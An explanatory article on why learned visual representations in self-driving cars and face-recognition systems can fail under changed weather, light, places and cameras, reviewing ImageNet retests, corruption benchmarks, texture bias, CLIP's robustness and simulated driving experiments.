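# Why robust visual representations matter in self-driving cars and surveillance cameras

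## What a vision system learns, and why changed conditions can make it unsafe

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are, and whose face it shows. Most current systems rely on neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by feeding it example images, often labeled with the right answers, and adjusting the numbers step by step until its outputs fit the examples. Driverless cars use vision networks to find pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings. Police forces use them to compare a face in surveillance footage with stored photographs, and some schools use them to look for guns in camera feeds.

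In all of these systems, the network first turns the image into a list of numbers, called its learned representation, and bases every later decision on that list. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs change in a specified way, so a pedestrian detector may be robust to rain but not to a low sun. This matters for safety because developers train and test a network on one set of images, but the public encounters it in other weather, light and places, often with a different camera. A high test score does not show that the representation will still work in those conditions.

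### From pixels to action

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, so a 640 by 640 image contains about 1.2 million numbers. The encoder passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the result is the representation. The task head, a smaller part of the network, turns the representation into an answer such as "pedestrian here" or a steering command. The encoder usually extracts one set of features that is used for every task, a practice that *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) criticises.

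Representations vary widely in size, as two networks used in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) show. DINO, a general-purpose encoder, reduces a picture of 518 by 518 pixels to 768 numbers, about one for every thousand input values. YOLOv8, an object detector, produces three grids of features, the finest with 80 by 80 cells for small objects and the coarsest with 20 by 20 for large ones. Together these grids hold more numbers than the input image. Even a large representation may lack a particular detail of the scene, because earlier layers can discard it.

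In a car, vision is part of a longer sequence, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings, perception components turn the recordings into concepts, a planner predicts what may happen next and chooses a course, and controllers carry it out. This kind of planner doesn't check the original images, so if perception reports an empty road, the planner computes a path for an empty road. Some newer designs replace these stages with a single network that turns images into steering, but the steering still depends on the representation.

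Face recognition also relies on learned representations. An operator submits a probe image, the picture to search with, and the software compares the image's representation with those of the stored pictures, called the gallery. If the score for a pair of faces exceeds a set value, the similarity threshold, the software reports a possible match. Any action is then up to a police officer.

### What the encoder discards

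Encoders routinely discard part of what an image contains, and no later stage can recover that part from the same image. The mathematical form of this fact is the data processing inequality. Write y for the fact of interest (is there a pedestrian?), x for the image and z for the representation. Because the encoder computes z from x alone,

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an encoder gives exactly the same list of numbers to a photograph of an empty road at night and to one of the same road with a man in dark clothes on it. Any task head must then give both the same answer, and for one of them that answer is wrong. A larger head does not help, and neither does more training of the head. A later frame or a radar might, because each brings in fresh information.

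Discarding information can help a classifier. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that the best possible classifier never does better on processed data than on raw data, but that a classifier trained on a finite number of examples can. In the two-class problem it analyses, some reduction in dimensions always lowers the error by removing variation unrelated to the classes. The proof assumes that the data encountered in use follow the same distribution as the training data. *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (2025) argues that if a network is accurate enough at its task, whatever its layers removed must have been irrelevant to that task. This inference holds only for images like those used to measure the accuracy. A faint dark texture that never mattered on daylight roads may be the only visible sign of a pedestrian at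 night.

The two night photographs are an extreme case because the encoder leaves no difference between them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested a milder form, using visibly different images from large photo collections to which CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, gave almost the same representation. The test had 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly, while most of the image-reading chatbots of late 2023 did worse than random guessing. Two chatbots that used CLIP as their encoder, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, largely struggled with the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP itself, with a correlation above 0.7 across nine kinds. The encoder is therefore the likely source of the errors, but its representations may still have contained a small difference that the rest of the system failed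 to use. Anyone who investigates a real failure faces the same ambiguity, which affects the choice of repair because a better task head could help only if the encoder had preserved the difference.

### When use differs from testing

Developers commonly report a network's benchmark accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed, published test set. Let P be the distribution behind the training and test images, meaning the whole range of scenes together with their relative frequencies, and let Q be the distribution of scenes in use. For a network f, let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then there are two expected errors:

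R(P) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over P

R(Q) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over Q

A test set estimates R(P), the vision system's expected error on the distribution P that its training data came from, but pedestrians' safety depends on R(Q), its expected error on the distribution Q that it encounters in use. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Inputs like the training data are in-distribution, and inputs unlike it are out-of-distribution.

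*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems, describes a standard way to estimate R(Q) from labelled examples drawn from P, along with its limits. The method weights each example x by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how often it occurs in use to how often it occurs in the data, and averages the weighted errors. It assumes that the right answer for a given image stays the same, which nobody can check without labels from the new conditions. The estimate also becomes very unstable when P and Q differ greatly. How serious these problems are depends on what has changed.

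The mildest change is in how often familiar scenes appear, such as more rain or more night driving. One such frequency is the base rate, the share of inputs that actually contain what the system is looking for. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a measured example, though for text requests rather than images. The system answered only requests that met a certified standard of reliability. When 30% of requests were outside its subject, a policy tuned to the old mix had a precision (the share of its accepted answers that were right) of only 0.753. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

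Changed appearance, technically called covariate shift, is harder. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pixels look different. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. The causes they list include blurred pictures from a faulty camera, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for US roads but imported to the UK. If P contains no night images, then p(x) is zero for all of them, and we cannot estimate the model's performance at night by weighting the daytime results.

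Finally, a network can encounter things that were not in its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe. A classifier with a fixed set of classes has no correct answer to give. Researchers do not agree on a name for this problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes, while Hodge and colleagues classify them as "label shift". Different kinds of shift also occur together. A snowstorm changes the look of every object, is probably rarer in the test set than on the road, and may bring out vehicles that are missing from the training images.

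Developers of driving systems try to limit these risks by declaring an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and times for which they intend the system to work. Hodge and colleagues note that safety is not guaranteed outside this domain. The system can also be unsafe within it, because the training data only approximate the domain. For example, a rare traffic sign may be part of the domain but appear in so few training images that the network never learned it.

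### Shortcuts

In the cases so far, the network has learned the right thing but met it in changed conditions. A network may also learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual example of cows. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

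An ordinary test set cannot reveal whether a network has learned to detect cows or only the grass they stand on. Developers typically split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets, so the cows in the test set stand on grass too, and a network that detects grass scores as well as one that detects cows. Distinguishing the two requires pictures that differ systematically from the training data. A larger collection does not necessarily help, because real cows mostly stand on grass.

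The ambiguity extends to cases where no one could name a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same training procedure can produce many different networks that score equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently once deployed. A developer who has only those scores has no reason to prefer one network over another, even though one may be much safer on the road. Experiments described later measure how large such differences get on damaged and newly collected photographs.

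### A test score and a winter

A published figure can be correct and still mislead, as an invented example shows. A pedestrian detector's recall, the share of the pedestrians present that it finds, is 99% in clear daylight and 85% at night or in rain. Each image contains one pedestrian. In the test set, 5% of the images are from night or rain, so overall recall is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 85% = 98.3%. In a winter when 40% of the images are from night or rain, recall falls to 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 85% = 93.4%. The detector then misses 66 of every thousand pedestrians, compared with 17 in the test set.

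| Invented example | Test set, 5% hard images | Winter, 40% hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in clear daylight | 9.5 | 6 |
| Missed at night or in rain | 7.5 | 60 |
| Missed in total | 17 | 66 |

Misses rise almost fourfold even though the model and its recall within each condition are unchanged, because the mix of conditions is different. This is the mildest kind of shift, and a developer who knew the recall in each condition and the winter's weather could have predicted the result exactly.

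*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes making developers do just that. It is meant for people who write safety cases, the structured arguments in which a company uses evidence to justify its claim that a system is acceptably safe. The paper calculates the overall rate of dangerous perception errors by multiplying the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adding the results. Weather bureaus can supply some of those frequencies, but estimating the error rates requires test images from every condition, and a test set with few hard images yields poor estimates. If the invented test set held 2,000 pedestrians, only 100 of them would be in hard images. By the paper's approximation, a measured recall of 85% on those 100 would have a 99% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

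Average accuracy can also hide weaknesses unrelated to weather. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares pedestrian detectors by the pose and visibility of the person. The detectors missed people significantly more often when an obstacle hid part of the body. Hiding the legs had the largest effect, as when someone stands behind a parked car. The detectors also did worse on people whose legs were aligned, which is common when people wait at a crossing.

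### Ten frames in a row

Accuracy per image also misleads because a car acts on a stream of images. Take another hypothetical detector, which runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. A single miss does little harm if the next frame corrects it. Suppose ten misses in a row are dangerous, because they last one second and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

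If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that any given ten frames in a row are all misses is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. The detector would have to watch a pedestrian continuously for about 34,000 years, on average, to miss ten frames in a row. The misses could instead all come from glare that lasts ten frames at a time, during which the detector finds nobody. If glare takes up 5% of the time, the miss rate per frame is still 5%, but a run of ten misses occurs every twenty seconds on average.

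Whether a vision system's errors are independent from one frame to the next depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues discuss a car that misjudges the position of an approaching car while waiting to turn left. They suggest that errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent between frames, but errors caused by the approaching car's reflective surface cannot, because the surface is still there in the next frame.

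In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested how missed detections affect driving. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving program, to a simulator and replaced Apollo's perception with a model that dropped objects for intervals of adjustable length. The simulated car followed another vehicle towards a red light. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered far more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

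But brief interruptions are not always harmless. In another of their scenarios, a pedestrian crossed the road. The perception system detected the person in every frame, a perfect result by a per-frame count of detections, but it sometimes registered the person as a new object. As the chance of that approached one half, the program could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it did not brake.

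In the failure cases shown in *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025), a paper on spotting dangerous traffic situations from video, blur and small object size led the detector to miss an object completely in two frames, several frames apart. By the time the detector registered the object, it was very close to the car. The module that judges danger had no history of the object to work from and gave it an attention score of only 0.56.

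### The safety argument

The pieces so far combine into an argument with six premises.

1. The system acts on its representation of the scene.
2. The inputs it meets in use differ from those on which developers tested it.
3. The representation can then lose or distort what matters for the decision.
4. Often nothing signals the loss.
5. Benchmark accuracy does not reveal it.
6. An error can injure or jail someone before anybody corrects it.

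The people who build and run such systems must therefore show that the systems are reliable in the conditions in which they will be used, restrict their use, or add other safeguards.

The fourth premise needs the most support, since one would expect a struggling system to report low confidence. One reason it may not is that a detector attaches confidence scores only to the objects it reports, so an object it misses has no score. Zimmermann and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases where the detector returns a confident, empty result although there are people in the picture. A detector can be just as confident about objects it reports wrongly. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, note that changes in the operating environment produce both overconfident errors and correct predictions with needlessly low confidence, so a developer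 cannot simply discard everything below some score. Safety checks that rely on the same perception can have the same problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a check that depends on whether the vision system classifies a route as clear, and warns that such checks "may fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the safety of autonomous machines, places the critical moment before the final command to the motors, when the system accepts a false picture of the world as a basis for action.

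The argument does not prove any particular car or camera unsafe. Several of its premises concern what can happen or often happens, and a system may encounter favorable conditions or be better than its test could show. But the premises do establish who has to produce evidence. The sixth is especially important to that conclusion, because a photo album that files a cow under "beach" satisfies the first five, and nobody demands a safety case for it. In a moving car there may be no time to correct an error, and a wrong face match can put a person in a cell before it is corrected.

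A developer or operator could reply to the argument in five ways, each addressing a different part of it. The first is to train better encoders on more images and more varied ones, which answers the third premise because the representation would then keep what matters even in unfamiliar conditions. The second answers the fourth premise by adding a runtime monitor, a component that checks during use whether the current input can be trusted. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues compares the detector's internal features with DINO's representation of the same picture and raises an alarm when the two diverge, while *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal activity of a 3D object detector over successive frames. The third is to combine more sensors with restricted operation, which reduces the dependence on any one camera and keeps the system away from conditions it does not yet handle well. The fourth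 is human review, which addresses the sixth premise by having a person check the output before it can cause harm. The fifth is to accept the conclusion but argue that a good overall safety record already satisfies it, because a fleet with enough miles and few enough injuries has shown its reliability under the conditions of use.

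## Image classifiers retested on new and damaged photographs

Researchers first measured the gap between test scores and wider performance in image classifiers, which are networks that name the main object in a photograph. Most of this work used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as goldfish and throne, which was one of the main measures of progress in computer vision for almost ten years. Mislabelling these photographs is harmless, but they are easier to control than traffic, and developers often reuse encoders trained on ImageNet for other tasks. The experiments mainly test the claim that benchmark accuracy does not show how well a representation will work in new conditions, and the results support it with some important exceptions.

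### Collecting the ImageNet test again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a second test set using the original procedure. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, viewed grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team then sampled ten pictures per category, 10,000 in all, so that selection frequencies were distributed much as in the original test set.

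Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain this, since with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over years of competition. The most recent networks should then have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. On average,

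new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in percent, so each point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one.

As a result, the two sets of pictures still differed somewhat, although the team had tried to avoid this. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they assembled two more test sets from the same candidates.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
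|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet the choice of pictures changed the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and its close equivalents.

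Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads every time. Keeping only those fair coins makes the two piles' records match, but each fair coin still has an even chance of landing tails on the next flip. Similarly, ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Flickr's unfiltered pictures are on average less recognisable than ImageNet's, so a high score is more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

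"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reports that when about 40 workers judged each picture, the average share who said the picture matched its label was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, the paper estimates that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained, give or take 1.5. The slope of the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy also fell from about 1.1 to 1.01, so the apparent advantage of the newer networks may not be real.

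This greatly weakens the claim that classifiers fail on new photographs that are just as easy as the old ones. It does not make the classifiers more reliable, because they still lost about eight points when the pictures became slightly less recognisable. People seem to cope better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on the two test sets. A self-driving car has to handle the unclear images that the makers of a test set can filter out.

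### Snow, blur and noise added by computer

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Several also occur in pictures from outdoor cameras, such as low-light noise, blur from camera movement, frost on the lens, snow and fog. The object in each picture stays the same, so the original labels still apply.

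Some damage is harder to see through than other damage, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network relative to AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on damage of kind c at severity s. Its corruption error for that kind is

CE(c) = sum of E(s, c) over the five severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet.

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, given as a percentage. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it measures only the error that the damage adds.

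ResNet-50, a widely used network that came several years after AlexNet, made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both clean and damaged pictures. Its error on clean pictures was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mean corruption error was 76.7%. But its relative score was 105%, which means that damage added slightly more errors than it did for AlexNet. Years of progress had made networks better at recognising objects in general but no better at withstanding damage. Some larger and newer designs improved on both corruption scores, including ResNeXt-101, which had a relative score of 80.1%.

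A developer who compared networks only by their accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures could also choose the worse one for a camera that has to work in bad weather. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures, at 25.6%, but a lower mean corruption error, at 73.4%.

A companion test used short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. Objects ahead of a moving car also change size in the camera's view, and unstable answers can matter even when most are right, as the simulated driving program showed when it lost track of a pedestrian's speed.

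Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training networks on the 15 kinds of damage used in their test. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle others, so a good score after such training would show only that the network had learned those 15 kinds.

### Odd angles and misleading textures

Objects can also look unfamiliar in a clear photograph. For ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, Barbu and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects with a phone app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. Its 113 categories shared with ImageNet contain 18,574 pictures. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), leading classifiers did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

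Odd angles were only part of the cause. ImageNet photographs often show a single object, whereas ObjectNet's show several, so a classifier may name the wrong one. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, gave the networks only the part of each picture that contained the labelled object. Their performance rose by around 20 to 30%, but ObjectNet remained much harder than ImageNet. The correction matters for interpreting the headline figure but less for safety, because a car's camera records uncropped street scenes.

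The networks may have failed in these ways because they had learned the wrong cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design at the time. They used software that repaints one picture in the surface texture of another, producing, for instance, a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four networks classified 1,280 such pictures. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50 labelled the example cat an Indian elephant with a score of 63.9%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

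A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the right category in its top five for 70.0% of the test photographs. Texture is thus a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and relying on it improves scores on ImageNet's own test set. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this shortcut is also fragile, because rain, snow and other noise easily distort texture but leave an object's overall shape fairly stable.

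To remove the shortcut, they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on repainted and ordinary pictures together reduced the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%, although the network had seen none of the 15 kinds of damage. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by about 1.5 points. When the team used this network as the encoder of an object detector, the detector's score on a standard test rose from 70.7 to 74.0. The detector's design was the same, which suggests that the better representation caused the improvement.

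Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the texture explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that pictures with conflicting cues confound the measurement by forcing a choice. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and compared how much worse people and networks performed. By this measure, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, the form of small parts, and modern designs and training substantially reduced that reliance. Both groups describe networks that depend on small details more than people do, but they disagree about which details, and this affects whether repainting the training pictures is the right fix.

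### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network can do better on a new test simply because it is better at everything. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness. They ran many ordinary networks on both the old and the new test and plotted each as a point, with its old accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical one. They fitted a line through the points, which gives the new accuracy β(x) to expect from a network with old accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is its height above that line:

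ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f).

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted can serve as a simple β. For ResNet-152, a network that scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test, the line predicts 66.7% on the new one. The network actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness was close to zero. A network with the same old score that reached 70% on the new test would have an effective robustness of 3.3 points.

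A training method can put a network above the line and still make it less accurate on new images. Networks trained on pictures altered to mislead them were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of similar-looking video frames. But for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the video test by an average of 8.5 points compared with normal training. Its accuracy on the old test fell even further, which lowered its expected score on the video test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test that a method produces, and say a useful method should raise both this and the network's height above the line.

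They applied these measures to 204 networks, 86 of which used a technique intended to improve robustness. Most of the techniques helped little or not at all on natural changes, meaning new photographs that nobody had altered. The main exception was training on far more pictures, but it didn't help reliably. On the new ImageNet test, one network trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection was slightly below it.

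Robustness to artificial damage was also a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Among networks not trained in the standard way, effective robustness on damaged pictures had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test. A good score on computer-made snow and blur therefore does not show that a network copes with change in general. This comparison cannot show whether such a score predicts performance in real snow, because none of the natural tests was about weather. Driving benchmarks with footage from real bad weather are better suited to that question.

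### How far the line can be trusted

The straight line is also the best argument for benchmarks. If new accuracy rises steadily with old accuracy, a developer who improves the benchmark score also improves performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than 3,000 trained models. The fit was almost perfect for the new ImageNet test, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line, and nearly as good for satellite pictures from later years (0.984). Models trained for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, stayed on the same line.

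Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each network has a skill s. Let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over all pictures gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

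For two test sets, numbered 1 and 2, it follows that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy₂) = u · Φ⁻¹(accuracy₁) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Neither u nor v depends on s, so on this transformed scale all networks fall on one line, and a harder second test (a larger μ₂) lowers the whole line. The model assumes that one number captures how good a network is and another how hard a picture is. A shortcut breaks that assumption, because a picture of a cow on a beach is hard for a network that detects grass and easy for one that detects cows.

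The linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy in new conditions fails in some of the cases that Miller and colleagues examined. In one, networks looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data and whose staining and imaging differed. Networks that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The fit was also loose, with an R² of 0.54, when networks trained only on wildlife pictures were tested on wildlife cameras in new locations, the case in the study closest to surveillance cameras. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship, so that networks with better test scores do worse in new conditions.

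A benchmark can therefore often show which of two networks is better, but a safety case also needs the chosen network's failure rate in new conditions. That rate depends on the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy in those conditions, if there is one, and only labelled pictures from those conditions can show where it lies.

### CLIP and the importance of varied data

In 2021, versions of CLIP, the encoder trained to match pictures with captions, scored well above the line. They could classify ImageNet's pictures from the category names without any training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, averaged results over seven natural changes and found that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new pictures by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places the CLIP models far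 above the line on the average of five such tests, including ObjectNet.

CLIP's developers suggested that this is because a network that has never trained on ImageNet cannot learn the shortcuts that work only there. But CLIP also differed from earlier networks in the number and variety of its training pictures and in its use of captions, and any of these might have helped. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the gain to the training data. Removing pictures from a training set at random lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had seen the same when they cut ImageNet to as little as a thirty-second of its size. The kinds of pictures therefore matter more than their number. For a driving system, this suggests that a smaller amount of footage from places and weather missing from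 the data will improve robustness more than another million sunny miles.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet networks on a wider set of tests and found that CLIP was more robust to natural changes but generally not on the rest of the benchmark. The new ImageNet test was an exception among the natural changes, since CLIP was above the line there but no more accurate than the standard networks.

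### Tests that the training data may have overtaken

Many newer encoders, including DINOv3, learn from very large image collections, often gathered from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of the damage in ImageNet-C is not new to a network trained on them. Recent networks score close to the maximum on the older tests, but it is unclear whether they have become more robust or were just trained on similar damage.

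The test photographs may also be in the training data. ImageNet and its 2019 re-test both drew on Flickr, and anyone can download ObjectNet, so a program that collects pictures from the web could have picked up some of them. This does not show that any particular network trained on them, but unless the developer has checked for copies, a high score on these tests is weaker evidence than it was in 2019.

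Li and colleagues responded with six new kinds of distortion, designed to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on web-scale collections. These were difficult for the models of the time, including the multimodal chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini. Even so, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, whereas people had usually done better in earlier comparisons. This supports the reply that better encoders can solve the problem, and it means the 2019 results describe the strongest current models poorly. But the result covers only the best models on six kinds of distortion, so it does not show that the network in a given car or camera is equally good.

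### Deliberately altered traffic signs

People can also deliberately alter traffic signs so that recognition networks overlook a real sign or report a false one. Academic researchers had shown this mostly on networks built for research. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not carry over well to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

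One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations where they have detected a sign, so a mistake in some frames need not change what the system reports. This memory is outside the encoder, so laboratory experiments on the network alone leave it out and can overstate the danger to a complete product. But the attacks that succeeded every time show that a buyer cannot assume any particular system has enough protection without testing it.

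## Driving models tested under changed weather, light, place and camera position

When a network steers a car, each small error moves the car and changes the next image, unlike an error in labeling separate photographs. These errors can build up until the car leaves its lane. Researchers therefore use closed-loop testing, in which the model drives, usually in a simulator. A simulator also lets researchers vary the conditions systematically.

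### Five factors, changed separately and together

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes each driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). Its main models learned to drive in a single environment, a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. The test environments differed from it in one, two or three factors. For example, the same kind of road at night differs in one factor, and a rainy city street with animals differs in three.

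The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives and computes what the camera would have seen if the car had steered differently. Each environment had 100 test drives. A drive lasted up to 200 steps at 30 frames a second, a little under seven seconds, and counted as a success if no event stopped it early.

Some of the models, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer (ViT), were trained only on the driving recordings. A ViT cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. Other models used DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large encoders already trained on general image collections, and fed the encoder's output to a small ViT that served as the task head. The encoders were frozen, so training on the driving recordings did not change them.

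| Successful drives (%) | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| ViT | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| ViT with DINO | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| ViT with CLIP | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| ViT with BLIP-2 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

In the training environment, the convolutional network, the plain ViT and the BLIP-2 model all completed 100% of their drives. With a single change, the convolutional network's completion rate fell by 59 points and the BLIP-2 model's by 11.

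Averaged over all changed environments, the plain ViT succeeded in 57.2% of drives, and the versions with large encoders succeeded in 84.0 to 88.5%. The large encoders were the main difference, so the plain ViT's representation was probably its weak point. However, the large encoders had very likely been trained on images of many city streets and night scenes, so the changed conditions may have been new only to the task head.

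The best-scoring model, BLIP-2, was also the slowest. The plain ViT took 16.8 milliseconds per picture, DINO about 2.4 times as long, CLIP about four times as long, and BLIP-2 nearly 2.4 seconds. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. BLIP-2's score of 88.5% is also low for drives this short. If failures were spread evenly, it would fail about once a minute.

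Giving the ViT 16 frames instead of one lowered its average to 49.2%. Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame models as more resilient to a first change, but the multi-frame ViT completed only 61% of drives in its training environment, so its completion rate had less room to fall.

### Which changes hurt most

The next table gives the average fall in success relative to each model's result in its training environment.

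| Change | Average fall (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2 |
| Day to night | 31.0 |
| Summer to spring | 15.2 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6 |
| Dry to rain | 6.9 |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6 |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8 |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0 |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3 |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6 |

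The city and the night together reduced successes by 28.6%, less than either change alone. If each had independently removed 31% of successes, the combined fall would have been about 52% (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again.

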